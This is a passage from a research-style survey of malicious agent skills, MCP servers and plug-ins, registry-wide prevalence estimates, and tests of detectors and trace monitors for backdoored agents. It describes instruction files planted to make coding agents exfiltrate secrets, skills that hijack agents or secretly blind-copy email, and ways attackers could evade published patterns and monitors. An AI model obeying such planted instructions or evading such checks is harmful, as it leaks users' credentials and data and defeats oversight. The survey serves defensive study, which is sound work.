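The same attacker also put similar credential-stealing code in two Python packages. Defenders identified the first within two hours of its appearance on PyPI and the second within one hour, while the altered skills stayed on skills.sh for about three weeks, until Zenity Labs reported them. This comparison is rough, since one attacker's experience can't establish how well either registry is monitored in general.

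### What an install count measures

By 2 August, the counters on skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the Paperclip family. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* gave this number in its headline as downloads. Zenity Labs notes that the counters record installs, not people, and says it does not know how many victims there were.

The install counters suggest that the number of users was much smaller. On 11 July the leading skill showed 7,800 installs and the six listed skills together showed 46,600, almost exactly six times as many. Later, individual skills showed close to 300,000 each, again about a sixth of the total. Most installations probably added the whole set, so each raised the total by six. That would mean about 300,000 installations of the set. The number of separate users could be much lower still, because some installations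 may have been repeats or made by automated systems.

After a skill was installed, the malicious command ran only if the agent opened the setup guide and followed it, which it might never do if Paperclip was already running. Zenity Labs therefore advises treating a machine as compromised if the attacker's program ran on it, and treating any other installation as an exposure to investigate. Some users installed the skills before 11 July, and their copies would have stayed clean unless they updated them.

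In other respects the count is too low, because it leaves out copies people took directly from GitHub or other collections of skills. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of the report but could not remove copies from users' machines. Zenity Labs does not know how many machines sent credentials to the attacker's server, which would be the most useful number.

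### Account tokens taken while a workflow ran

Plug-ins can also steal credentials during a task. Users of the n8n platform build automated workflows from ready-made steps, and other developers can add steps by publishing "community nodes" as npm packages. These nodes serve much the same purpose as an agent's plug-ins, and they run with the same access to the computer and the network as n8n itself.

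*n8mare on auth street* (Raj and Plate, 2026) describes a malicious n8n node that posed as a connection to Google Ads. The user entered Google account details in a form, as a real connection would require, and n8n encrypted and stored them. When the workflow ran, the node requested the details through n8n's standard function, and n8n decrypted and returned them. The node then sent them to the attacker's server, along with the computer's name and network hardware address.

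The attacker disguised this transmission as a licence check and included a licence key field in the form to make the check look plausible. The stolen details included a refresh token, which a program can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user to log in again, so the attacker could keep using the account after the workflow had finished.

Encrypting the stored credentials did not prevent the theft, because the platform has to decrypt them for any node allowed to use them. A trial installation on an isolated machine would not have revealed the theft either, unless the tester entered credentials and ran a workflow.

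Raj and Plate could describe the mechanism in detail because they recovered the original code from debugging files the attacker had accidentally published. They don't report whether the node also managed advertisements as promised, or how many people lost credentials.

They found nine malicious packages in all, several of which had random strings of letters as names. One of these had no clear description but was still downloaded 3,498 times in a week. Few people are likely to have found it and chosen it for their work, although the attacker may have sent victims directly to it. That is more than twice the total downloads for postmark-mcp, which gives further reason to doubt that one download in five represents an active user.

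### Copied skills and planted instruction files

Two other campaigns in 2026 exploited the popularity of coding agents, which write and run software for developers. In November, the security company AIR described one it named TrojanPony. The attacker had used GitHub since July to publish fake "improved" versions of well-known skills and plug-ins for Claude Code and similar agents. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* reports that the copies worked like the originals, apart from the malware.

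Each copy included a renamed but genuine, signed updater for the text editor Notepad++. When the updater started, it loaded a malicious file from its own folder, and that file installed a program that could download a credential stealer. One fake skill launched the updater during installation, and another launched it each time the agent used the skill's main function, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). A user who found the updater might have trusted it because its signature was valid.

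AIR found the malware in 487 public repositories on 26 November. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), breaks this number down: 413 were surviving copies of the malicious skills, 51 were connected to a fake version of a video game, 20 belonged to one or more legitimate developers whose repositories the attacker had altered, and three offered fraudulent desktop apps. The total measures how far the files had spread, but gives little indication of how many different plug-ins carried them or how many people ran them. Five of the repositories had 2,482 stars between them, and the researchers suspected that someone had inflated the number to make the repositories look trustworthy.

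The TrapDoor campaign, which began on 22 May 2026, reached agents less directly. The Hacker News (2026), citing the security company Socket, reports more than 34 malicious packages on npm, PyPI and Crates.io, the registry for the Rust programming language. The packages searched developers' machines for credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. Many had names that suggested security checks or language-model tools.

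Some of the npm packages also planted instruction files, which coding agents read when they start work on a project and treat as standing guidance from the developer. The planted files contained instructions to run a "security scan" that would find secrets and send them out. Removing the package would not necessarily remove the file, so an agent might repeat the theft in a later session.

The attackers also proposed adding such files to several open-source projects, including browser-use and LangChain. Socket thinks they were testing whether the files would be accepted through the normal process for outside contributions. The Hacker News does not report that any project accepted one, so these attempts are not evidence that data was stolen.

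### Trust first, theft later

These attackers relied on trust that others had earned, or on signs of trustworthiness that are easy to produce. Only some of the plug-ins were ever free of malicious code.

| Case | Reason to trust it | Clean version first? | Access it used |
|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | Postmark's name and code | Yes, for about two days | The user's mail account |
| Paperclip skills | Paperclip's name and a rising install count | Yes, for about six days | The agent's ability to run commands |
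| n8n node | Appearance of a Google Ads connection | None reported | Credentials the user entered for it |
| Fake Claude Code skills | Names and functions of popular skills | None reported | The user's ability to run programs |
| TrapDoor packages | Names that suggested useful tools | None reported | Files and commands on the developer's machine |

Only postmark-mcp and the Paperclip skills are clear cases of clean plug-ins that became malicious through an update. An MCP server from Postman, a company unrelated to Postmark, may be a third. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) lists three consecutive releases of that server as malicious, but it doesn't give enough detail to show whether they took data from agents' work.

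In both clear examples, the clean phase was short. A plug-in with a familiar name or a place on a trending list can gain users without months of good service. An attacker who waited months would be harder to catch, because by then users would have seen the plug-in work well. Users who had pinned either plug-in to its clean contents would have avoided the later change, but only until they chose to update.

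The user would not have seen a request for new permissions either. Version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp needed the same mail key as version 1.0.15, and an agent that could install Paperclip could already run commands and read files. The shop would have granted that access so that its agent could answer customers, and the plug-in could use all of it from the next update onward.

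## Counts of malicious skills in public registries

Case reports can't show how common malicious plug-ins are, so researchers and security companies have searched whole registries of skills. Their estimates of the malicious share range from 0.16 per cent to about 20 per cent. Much of the gap arises because they searched different registries at different times and counted different things.

### From 98,380 skills to 157

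*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the lowest estimate, based on 98,380 skills collected in January 2026 from two registries, skills.rest and SkillsMP. Both list skills from public GitHub repositories without vetting them.

The researchers first searched for 14 patterns, most of them known from earlier attacks. These included collecting keys, downloading and running outside code, and hiding instructions in comments. They used text-matching rules for the scripts and added a language model for the written instructions, because attackers can word a malicious instruction in many ways. This search flagged 4,287 skills.

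A match is weak evidence, since a legitimate backup tool also reads files and sends them elsewhere. Liu and colleagues therefore ran all 4,287 skills in containers (isolated environments) and recorded their network connections, file access and system calls. They planted fake API and SSH keys in the containers for malicious skills to steal. Within the 60-second time limit, 762 skills did something suspicious, such as sending out a fake key or connecting to an address not listed in their documentation.

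Two researchers then reviewed the 762 skills independently. They confirmed a skill only if both judged it at least probably malicious, which left 157. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools that do sensitive work, such as credential managers and security testing programs.

These numbers give two rates:

157 ÷ 98,380 = 0.16 per cent of all the skills

157 ÷ 4,287 = 3.7 per cent of the flagged skills

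Only the first rate estimates how common malicious skills are. The second rate describes the results of the pattern search, which flagged about 26 unconfirmed skills for each confirmed one.

The registries' maintainers reviewed the 157 cases themselves and removed or delisted all of them, which supports the researchers' judgement. Delisted skills may remain on GitHub.

### Who published the 157 skills

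Liu and colleagues describe two main types of attacker. "Data thieves" account for 110 of the skills. These skills download and run outside code, and often collect credentials as well. "Agent hijackers" account for 16, which use written instructions to override what the user or the system has told the agent. Eight skills fit both descriptions, and the remaining 23 fit neither.

A single actor published 85 of the 157 malicious skills, or 54.1 per cent. Each imitated a different brand, and all shared 26 identical lines of text. In those lines, the actor assured users that their credentials were never transmitted, but the skills downloaded and ran the actor's code. Excluding this actor's skills leaves 72, or 0.07 per cent of the collection.

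A few of the skills took data from the agent's work. One contained instructions to blind-copy every email to the attacker without asking or telling the user, which postmark-mcp did in code. Another used Claude Code's hooks, commands that run automatically before or after each tool call, to send the results to an outside server. A third routed the agent's requests to its model through the attacker's server, which exposed every prompt.

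At least one of the 157 may be a researchers' demonstration. Liu and colleagues describe a near-exact copy of a PowerPoint skill with three added lines that make the agent run a "backup" script, which uploads the user's file. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a PowerPoint skill with a script of the same name that does the same thing, and cites a GitHub repository whose name suggests a collection of prompt-injection examples. A registry that lists whatever it finds on GitHub could easily include such a demonstration.

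### ClawHavoc

Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc* (2026) dates the first malicious skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry, to 27 January 2026 and reports that seven accounts uploaded 386 on 31 January alone. The next day, Koi reported checking all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and finding 341 malicious ones, or 11.9 per cent. It traced 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

Publishing on ClawHub required little more than an instruction file and a GitHub account at least one week old. Li and colleagues point out that the attackers needed only the time to prepare a package for each attempt. ClawHub did not verify publishers' identities, so it could not tell the attackers' accounts from those of honest newcomers in advance.

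Most of the malicious skills had professional-looking documentation that falsely told users they had to install another program first. On a Mac, this program was Atomic Stealer, which takes saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. On Windows, the program came in a password-protected archive that automated scanners could not open.

According to Koi's breakdown, 338 of the 341 skills included instructions to install or run something extra. The other three had malicious code of their own. Two were prediction-market search tools that gave the attacker control of the machine when the agent ran an ordinary search. The third, disguised as a weather tool, sent out the agent's settings file, where users often keep their keys. Koi's count therefore consists mostly of skills with fake installation steps, and only about 1 per cent had backdoors that act while the skill is working.

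Later counts were higher. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub, or 7.7 per cent of a registry that had grown to over 10,700 skills. Antiy CERT had already counted 1,184 malicious packages by 5 February. They came from twelve publisher accounts, two of which had uploaded 1,067 of them.

Antiy CERT's total is probably higher because it counted something different. It searched ClawHub's historical records and attributed 677 packages to the most active account and 390 to the second. Zhao and colleagues, who examined an April snapshot of ClawHub, attributed 354 and 198 skills to the same two accounts. Both of Antiy CERT's figures are nearly twice as high, so it may have counted different versions of a skill as separate packages. Antiy CERT's total would fall from 1,184 to 669 with Zhao and colleagues' figures for these two accounts.

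### The claim that a fifth of ClawHub was malicious

*SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) repeats Cisco's March 2026 claim that ClawHavoc had planted over 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, roughly 20 per cent of the registry.

The 824 malicious skills would make up 20 per cent of ClawHub only if the registry had about 4,000 skills. That was roughly its size in early February, when Antiy CERT counted 3,498 skills left after the first removals. By the time Koi had found 824 malicious skills, the registry was more than twice that size. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of 18,412 skills for 9 March, of which 824 would be 4.5 per cent. The 20 per cent figure therefore seems to come from dividing a later count of malicious skills by an earlier size of the registry.

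Even 7.7 per cent may be too high an estimate of the share of installable skills that were malicious in mid-February. Koi's count of 824 appears to be a running total, and ClawHub had already removed many of the first malicious skills by then.

An early estimate from the security company Bitdefender is more plausible. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, reports that Bitdefender found malicious content in about 17 per cent of the skills it analysed in the platform's first few weeks. A rate this high is possible in a small registry just after attackers had uploaded hundreds of skills, but it would not have lasted as the registry grew.

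### Deliberate theft and careless leaks

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, separated skills that leak credentials by mistake from skills written to steal them. They drew a random sample of 17,022 skills from the 170,226 that SkillsMP had listed by 12 February 2026. They searched the code and instructions for signs of credential handling, ran the suspicious skills with fake credentials, and classified the results by hand.

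The sample contained 520 skills that leaked credentials or were built to steal them, about 3.1 per cent of the total. Of these, 437 leaked credentials through carelessness and 83, or 0.49 per cent of the sample, were malicious. Counting all 520 as malicious would overstate the number of malicious skills more than sixfold.

The most common mistake was printing a key while debugging. In an ordinary program, the key might appear only on the developer's screen, but an agent framework passes printed output to the model, so someone who can question the agent may be able to extract the key. Other developers left working keys in their published code.

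Chen and colleagues found malicious skills at a rate of 0.49 per cent, more than twice the 0.19 per cent (136 of 73,193 skills) that Liu and colleagues found on the same registry a few weeks earlier. The two teams share several members, but their methods differed. Chen and colleagues held multi-turn conversations with the skills they tested, which may have exposed behaviour that a one-minute automated run would miss. Their sample also included older skills that were no longer active.

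### ESET's scans

The security company ESET (2026) published the largest count in July, in its threat report for the first half of the year. Between March and May, the number of different skills it had scanned rose from 60,000 to almost 900,000. The number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000, and the number it considered suspicious rose from around 10,000 to over 25,000.

The number of malicious skills ESET found rose fivefold, but the number of skills it scanned rose fifteenfold, so the malicious share fell from about 1 per cent to 0.3 per cent. The higher count therefore does not show that skills were becoming more dangerous. The fall in the share is equally hard to interpret, because the later scans may have covered different registries.

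ESET also used a broad definition of "malicious". It counted skills for attacking company networks, including some that their authors presented as tools for administration or education. ESET says authorised security testers have legitimate uses for such tools. Another blocked skill loaded the user's API key to analyse videos with Google's Gemini model. ESET said it was concerned that the author could later change the instructions to steal the key. A researcher who required evidence of theft would probably not have counted this skill.

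### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Registry and date | What it counted | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and SkillsMP, January 2026 | Skills that misbehaved in a test and that two reviewers judged malicious | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% |
| ESET | Popular repositories, March to May 2026 | Skills blocked as malicious | Over 3,000 of almost 900,000 | About 0.3% |
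| Chen and colleagues | SkillsMP, February 2026 | Malicious skills found in a study of credential leaks | 83 of 17,022 | 0.49% |
| Zhao and colleagues | ClawHub, April 2026 | Skills confirmed by hand after automated analysis | 627 of 66,157 | 0.95% |
| Koi | ClawHub, mid-February 2026 | Malicious skills found since the first audit | 824 of over 10,700 | 7.7% |
| Koi | ClawHub, around 1 February 2026 | Malicious skills found in an audit of the whole registry | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% |
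| Cisco, cited by Ou and colleagues | ClawHub, March 2026 | Skills planted by ClawHavoc | Over 800 | About 20% |

Estimates depend on the registry because attackers concentrated on ClawHub. Even the lowest ClawHub estimate is about six times Liu and colleagues' figure. They collected their skills from other registries in January, so they could not have measured the wave of uploads that reached ClawHub at the end of that month.

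Figures for ClawHub differ mostly because they were collected at different times. Koi disclosed its first count the day after the largest known burst of malicious uploads, when the registry was still small. By April, ClawHub had 23 times as many skills. If Koi's 341 malicious skills had all stayed online and attackers had added no more, their share would have fallen from 11.9 to 0.5 per cent.

The count can change with the definition, even for the same set of skills. Zhao and colleagues cite the security company Snyk's audit of 3,984 skills, which found at least one security problem in 1,467 (37 per cent), a critical problem in 534 (13 per cent) and confirmed malicious content in 76 (1.9 per cent).

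Scanner results are especially easy to misread, because counting every flagged skill as malicious would make a registry look more dangerous than the evidence supports. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 ClawHub listings. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them (39 per cent), but all three flagged only 446 (0.7 per cent). The scanner based on a language model labelled 22,862 skills "suspicious" and only one "malicious".

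Holzbauer and colleagues re-examined 2,887 cases in which two scanners had both flagged a skill, comparing each skill with the GitHub project it came from. Only 15 cases, or 0.52 per cent, still looked suspicious. This is a share of skills that scanners had already flagged, so it is not comparable with the rates in the table. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that their method could also clear a malicious skill whose author had written a convincing project around it.

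Some malicious skills do not steal data. Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. One gave financial advice that sent users through links that could earn its author a commission, and another drew agents into a scheme to inflate the price of a cryptocurrency.

Duplicates affect both the number of malicious skills and the size of the registry. Holzbauer and colleagues downloaded 296,389 skills from three registries and GitHub, and had 238,180 after removing identical copies. Chen and colleagues traced one malicious payload to 330 files in 70 repositories, under 15 skill names. A researcher could reasonably count this as one attack or as hundreds of malicious files.

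Mass publishing affects the estimates most. In Zhao and colleagues' count, two accounts published 552 of the 627 malicious skills, and the remaining 75 make up 0.11 per cent of the registry. Excluding the ClawHavoc campaign leaves six malicious skills in Koi's first audit, or 0.21 per cent, and excluding the brand imitator brings Liu and colleagues' figure to 0.07 per cent. The highest of these three rates is three times the lowest, whereas with the mass-published skills included, the highest rate is more than seventy times the lowest.

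This agreement is rough, particularly because six skills are too few for a reliable rate. The mass campaigns did endanger anyone who used ClawHub at the time, but they are easier to find and remove than scattered attacks because a few accounts publish hundreds of similar skills. By 15 July, ClawHub no longer listed any of the 552 skills from the two largest publishers. Only 23 of Zhao and colleagues' 627 skills were still identifiable in its records, and ClawHub had labelled all 23 malicious or suspicious.

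### What the counts leave out

Liu and colleagues' test could have missed a skill that waits for longer than 60 seconds, or for a particular date or request, before attacking. To see what they had missed, they reviewed 413 of the 4,130 flagged skills they had not confirmed as malicious. About 1.9 per cent of this sample were attacks that needed several sessions to work. If that rate holds for all 4,130, they missed about 80 such attacks, which would raise their count of malicious skills by half, to around 235.

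Another 93.2 per cent of the sample contained dormant triggers that had not activated within the time limit. Scaled up, that would be about 3,850 skills, or 3.9 per cent of the whole collection. Liu and colleagues do not establish that all these triggers would have led to malicious behaviour, and plenty of honest code runs only under certain conditions. They treat 157 as a lower bound, and they cannot tell from their check whether the true number is slightly higher or many times higher. They also never ran the 94,093 skills that matched none of their patterns.

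Running the skills for longer would still miss some leaks that happen during normal tasks. To find them all, researchers would have to give thousands of different skills realistic accounts and tasks, which is much harder than planting a fake key.

These samples do not include skills that companies write for their own staff or that people pass to one another directly. Liu and colleagues also left out MCP servers, so they could not have counted postmark-mcp. Their rate should not be applied to npm or PyPI, where attackers face different publishing rules and users install different kinds of software.

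A registry can also become more dangerous without new listings, as the altered Paperclip skills showed. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills whose listings pointed to seven abandoned GitHub repositories. The owners had changed their account names, so an attacker could have registered the old names and replaced the skills' contents. One of these skills had 2,032 recorded downloads.

These counts don't show how many people lost data. Antiy CERT recorded 14,285 downloads of 60 malicious packages that were still online, an average of 238 each. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) attributes 247,000 confirmed installations and $2.3 million in stolen cryptocurrency to ClawHavoc. The installation figure averages about 209 for each of the 1,184 packages, close to Antiy CERT's average, so it may be based on downloads. Koi's account of the campaign doesn't count victims or estimate losses,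 so it can't confirm either of Tencent's figures.

Even a reliable count of installations would not equal the number of victims, because most ClawHavoc skills did no harm until someone followed the fake installation steps. An email skill that secretly copied messages could expose thousands of customers through one busy user, but would add only one to the count.

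## Tests of tools that detect backdoored agents and plug-ins

Hundreds of thousands of skills are too many to read by hand, so registries and users rely on software to find the malicious ones. Some detectors inspect a plug-in's files before anyone installs it, which can prevent a leak but requires predicting what the files will do. Others monitor a running agent and raise an alarm if its behaviour looks wrong. These rely on what the agent has actually done, so the alarm may come after the data has leaked. The main tests of inspection use skills, and their results may not apply to MCP servers.

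### Pattern rules and language-model review

The simplest detectors search a skill's files for known warning signs, such as a command that opens a credential file or one that downloads a script and immediately runs it. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested 530 such patterns in *SkillGate*, using 1,500 real skills and 150 hand-made malicious ones. The patterns matched 90 per cent of the malicious skills but also 27.1 per cent of the harmless ones. Pattern rules take little compute and always produce the same result for the same files, but they can't distinguish theft from actions that are part of the skill's job.

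A language model can read the instructions and scripts together and judge whether an action makes sense for the advertised task. SkillGate combines this review with pattern rules to save money. A file that matches no pattern passes without further checks. When a file does match, SkillGate sends up to 20 short extracts from around the matches to a language model, which makes the final decision. This reduced the false-positive rate to 1.13 per cent and used 77 per cent fewer input tokens than sending every file in full. But the share of malicious skills caught fell to 76.9 per cent, because the model cleared some that the patterns had correctly flagged.

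The patterns also limit what the model can detect. Fifteen of the 150 malicious skills matched none of them, so those files never reached the model. Yang and colleagues assumed an attacker who did not know about SkillGate, but they have published the patterns, so a real attacker could reword a skill until it matched none of them.

The model's verdicts were not stable either. In three runs over three weeks, SkillGate wrongly flagged 7, 24 and 20 harmless skills. The researchers think the provider may have updated the model during that time.

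### Following data through a skill

An attacker can spread a theft over several files that each look harmless. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALSKILLS*, give the example of a skill for troubleshooting remote connections. Its instructions tell the agent to prepare a diagnostic bundle, a settings file adds the user's cloud credentials to the bundle, and a script uploads it. The theft becomes clear only when someone connects the three:

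credential file → diagnostic bundle → upload to a remote server

Their detector, MalSkills, looks for such connections by combining symbolic analysis, which applies fixed rules to the structure of code, with a language model. It first lists sensitive operations, such as reading a file, running a command or contacting a server. The rules find these operations in code, and the model finds those described in the written instructions or performed through unfamiliar libraries. MalSkills then identifies the file, address or data each operation uses and links the operations in a graph. Finally, it compares the graph with known malicious patterns and uses the model to judge whether the flow of data makes sense for the skill's purpose.

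Wang and colleagues tested MalSkills on 100 malicious skills recovered from ClawHub's history and 100 popular harmless ones. It caught 92 of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5 of the harmless ones. Cisco's Skill Scanner, which also uses a language model, caught 93 but wrongly flagged 22.

The researchers then removed one part of MalSkills at a time. Without the rules that find sensitive operations, it caught only 27 malicious skills. Without the model's final judgement, it wrongly flagged 49 harmless ones. Removing the model's search for operations reduced detections by only one, and removing the known malicious patterns changed nothing. In this test, the useful parts were the rules that collect evidence and the model that judges it. The other parts may matter more against new attacks, since all the malicious skills in the test came from known attacks.

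The choice of model also mattered. With five different models, MalSkills caught between 70 and 95 of the 100 malicious skills.

Wang and colleagues also ran MalSkills on 150,108 skills from seven registries. It flagged 620, and the researchers manually confirmed that 400 were malicious. Of these, 262 were in three registries that already ran security scanners: 230 on ClawHub, 25 on Skills Directory and 7 on skills.sh. The registries had not yet confirmed the findings when the study appeared. Attacks were therefore getting past the scanners, but the share they missed can't be calculated from this sample because it did not include skills the registries had already blocked.

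The 220 unconfirmed flags amount to about 0.15 per cent of all the skills. A false-positive rate of 5 per cent, as in the smaller test, would have produced about 7,500 false positives. The popular skills in that test were probably harder to recognise as harmless than typical ones, perhaps because they do more sensitive work. Nobody knows how many malicious skills MalSkills missed among the 149,488 it did not flag.

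### Reading only the passages that attract attention

Having a capable language model read every skill in full is expensive. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) reduced the cost by using attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of a text influences how a model processes the rest. They reasoned that a malicious instruction works only if the agent's model attends to it.

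Their detector splits a skill into passages, such as paragraphs, list items and blocks of code. A small model with half a billion parameters then processes the whole skill, with a prompt to work out which instructions matter for the agent's behaviour. For each token *i*, the detector calculates *Aᵢ*, the average attention that the token receives from the end of the input across the model's last four layers. The score of a passage *s* is the sum over its tokens:

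score(s) = Σ Aᵢ, for all tokens i in s

A larger model checks whether any of the five highest-scoring passages is malicious, so the small model only has to rank the malicious passage among the top five.

Checking 134,934 skills from three registries this way cost about $34. Having the same large model read every skill in full would have cost about $76. Two of the researchers reviewed 359 flagged skills. They classed 131 as malicious, 80 as security-testing tools that could also be used for attacks, and 27 as false alarms. They could not agree on the other 121.

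Etteib and colleagues report a precision (the share of flagged skills that are malicious) of 83 per cent. This figure is based on 131 malicious skills out of 158, which excludes the testing tools and the disputed cases. Of all 359 flagged skills, 36 per cent were confirmed as malicious. The share would be 70 per cent if every disputed skill were malicious.

The attention-based detector found 109 of the 131 malicious skills, and the large model found 81 when it read the skills in full. The 131 include only skills that at least one of the two methods found, so neither number shows what share of all malicious skills a method catches. In a laboratory test with known answers, which gives a better idea of that share, the detector caught only 11 of 21 malicious skills and raised no false alarms on 120 harmless ones. The malicious passage ranked among the top five passages in 18 of the 21, so most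 of the misses were errors by the large model.

One of the confirmed skills, which offered stock analysis, leaked data during normal work. One line in its settings sent all its requests through the attacker's proxy server, so the attacker could read every query and alter the answers without running a command or opening a file on the user's machine.

The detector is designed to find malicious instructions, not malicious code in a skill's scripts. It also had trouble with encoded installation commands that the splitting step had not separated from the surrounding text, which accounted for 13 of the 22 confirmed skills it missed.

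### Comparing detectors on MalSkillBench

In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared existing detectors on a much larger collection of 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 of the most downloaded skills on ClawHub, which they treated as harmless. Of the malicious skills, 703 came from real attacks and 27 from the detectors' own test files. They generated the other 3,214 with a language model and ran each one with an agent in a container. They kept a generated skill only if the malicious behaviour appeared or, for attacks through written instructions, if the agent recognised the attack and refused.

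They tested nine tools in twelve configurations. The table shows four of these. The last two columns cover only skills from real attacks.

| Detector | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Malware-delivery skills caught (of 609) | Data-theft skills caught (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% | 97.0% | 83.3% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 100% | 77.8% |
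| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 72.9% | 77.8% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 99.3% | 16.7% |

In tests by Guo and colleagues, the Sentry scanner caught 97.6 per cent of attacks through written instructions. This doesn't support the claim in their summary that the strongest detector "collapses" on such attacks. Sentry's main weakness is that it flagged 937 harmless skills. Other detectors did have more trouble with written instructions than with code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2 per cent of attacks in code but only 74.8 per cent of attacks in instructions, and Cisco's scanner without a language model caught 46.9 per cent in code and 18.7 per cent in instructions.

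VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many antivirus programs, caught 87.9 per cent of the real attacks but only 21.6 per cent of the whole collection. Most of the real attacks told users to install a fake prerequisite that delivered malware, which antivirus programs are built to recognise. Some may also have been easier to catch because researchers had already reported them publicly. VirusTotal caught only 3 of the 18 real data-theft skills and 3 of the 33 that stole credentials.

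ClawHub uses VirusTotal alongside its own scanner. This may help explain why Wang and colleagues found 230 malicious skills there, since they classed 204 of them as data theft.

Combining tools did not make detection reliable. Guo and colleagues paired scanners made for ordinary software packages with detectors made for prompt injection. When an alarm from either tool counted as a detection, some pairs caught every malicious skill, but one of these also flagged every harmless skill. When both tools had to agree, the pairs with no false alarms caught at most 5 per cent of the malicious skills. They explain that the tools check code and instructions separately, while an attack often shows up as a mismatch between these and the skill's advertised task.

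### New collections and disguised skills

A detector can score very differently on different test collections. Ou and colleagues tested several scanners on MalSkillBench and on the 157 real malicious skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed. One scanner, SkillWard, caught 60.7 per cent of the malicious skills in MalSkillBench but only 7.1 per cent of the 157. The share caught by Cisco's pattern rules fell from 25.7 to 7.2 per cent. More than half of the 157 shared one actor's template, so a scanner that missed that template would catch fewer than half of them.

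Ou and colleagues' own detector, SkillLite, was more consistent. It caught 86.9 per cent of the malicious skills in MalSkillBench and 73.7 per cent of the 157, with a false-positive rate of about 5 per cent on both collections. It uses a model small enough to run on a company's own computer, so the company does not have to send private code elsewhere. Fixed rules collect the suspicious behaviour, then the model infers what the skill should need for its stated purpose and checks whether the behaviour fits. The same model caught only 47.4 per cent of the malicious skills in MalSkillBench when given the files without this preparation. SkillLite mainly missed attacks in which the sensitive behaviour seemed to fit the skill's purpose.

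Another approach is to run a skill before installing it. *SkillSentry* (2026) describes a detector that runs skills in decoy environments and watches what they do. An attacker can disguise a skill by rewording its instructions or rearranging its code, but the skill still has to take the data and send it out. On disguised skills, SkillSentry's average false-positive rate was 8.2 per cent, compared with 31.7 per cent for the best competing scanner on each type of disguise. A scanner called SkillSpector caught every disguised attack, but only by flagging 80 to 93 per cent of the harmless skills. Running a skill reveals only what it does during the test, which also limited Liu and colleagues' 60-second runs.

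### Watching an agent at work

A user could watch for leaks by checking each tool call before approving it. But Pallakonda and colleagues expect that as the agent keeps producing correct results, the user will start approving calls automatically and read only the agent's summaries. Automatic monitors are meant to check the calls instead.

Some monitors examine the model's internal activity. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes one called MindGuard, which uses attention to detect when a poisoned tool description has influenced the model's decision. MindGuard performed well in tests, but it relies on internal activity that people who use a model through a provider's service usually can't see. Other monitors examine the agent's traces, and the same paper cites one that wrongly flagged 66.7 per cent of harmless traces.

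*Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) tested whether a trace monitor trained on one model works on another. Sanna collected 1,198 traces from agents using six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Half of the traces contained a backdoor, which Sanna simulated either by putting malicious examples in the agent's instructions or by replacing its tools with versions that copied data to a simulated outside address. Sanna did not change the models' weights, so the study did not test the kind of backdoor that Boisvert and colleagues trained into their models.

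The monitor summarised each trace with 51 measurements, such as how long the steps took, which tools the agent used and in what order, and how much data went in and out. A classifier trained on 160 traces from one model then labelled 40 new traces from each of the six models.

The monitor labelled 92.7 per cent of traces correctly on the model it was trained on, but only 49.2 per cent on the other models, which is no better than chance. Timing varied most between models, so a pause that was normal for one could look suspicious in another. Sanna acknowledges that some of this variation may have come from the providers' servers.

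Accuracy recovered to 90.6 per cent when Sanna trained the monitor on traces from all six models and labelled each trace with the model that produced it. Most of the improvement came from the broader training, since a monitor trained on the same traces without the model names reached 89.8 per cent, a difference of about two traces out of about 240. Either version needs examples of backdoored behaviour from every model in use, which a defender facing an unknown backdoor won't have.

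Sanna's selection of traces makes the task look easier than it is. Each backdoored trace had to differ from the average harmless trace by more than one standard deviation (a measure of normal variation) on at least two of the 51 measurements, which excluded the subtlest leaks. The threshold is fairly low, since many harmless traces would also pass it, and Sanna does not report how many backdoored traces it removed.

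The simulated attacks were also easy to notice. Agents with poisoned instructions read 12.3 files on average, compared with 2.1 for harmless ones. With the altered tools, the longest step took 12.3 seconds on average, compared with 4.1 seconds without them. A real attacker could avoid both signs by copying only the data the agent was already handling and sending it in the background. Sanna notes that attackers who know the measurements could design their backdoors to evade them.

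### Why most alarms could be false

An accuracy of 92.7 per cent sounds high, but half of the traces in Sanna's test were malicious. Suppose instead that one session in 1,000 leaks data, and that the monitor misses 7.3 per cent of leaks and wrongly flags 7.3 per cent of harmless sessions. As shares of all sessions, the alarms would be:

Real alarms: 0.001 × 0.927 = 0.000927

False alarms: 0.999 × 0.073 = 0.072927

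Share of alarms that are real: 0.000927 ÷ (0.000927 + 0.072927) ≈ 1.3 per cent

If the online shop's agent handled 200 sessions a day, its owner would have to investigate about 15 false alarms a day to find one real leak every five or six days. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09 per cent.

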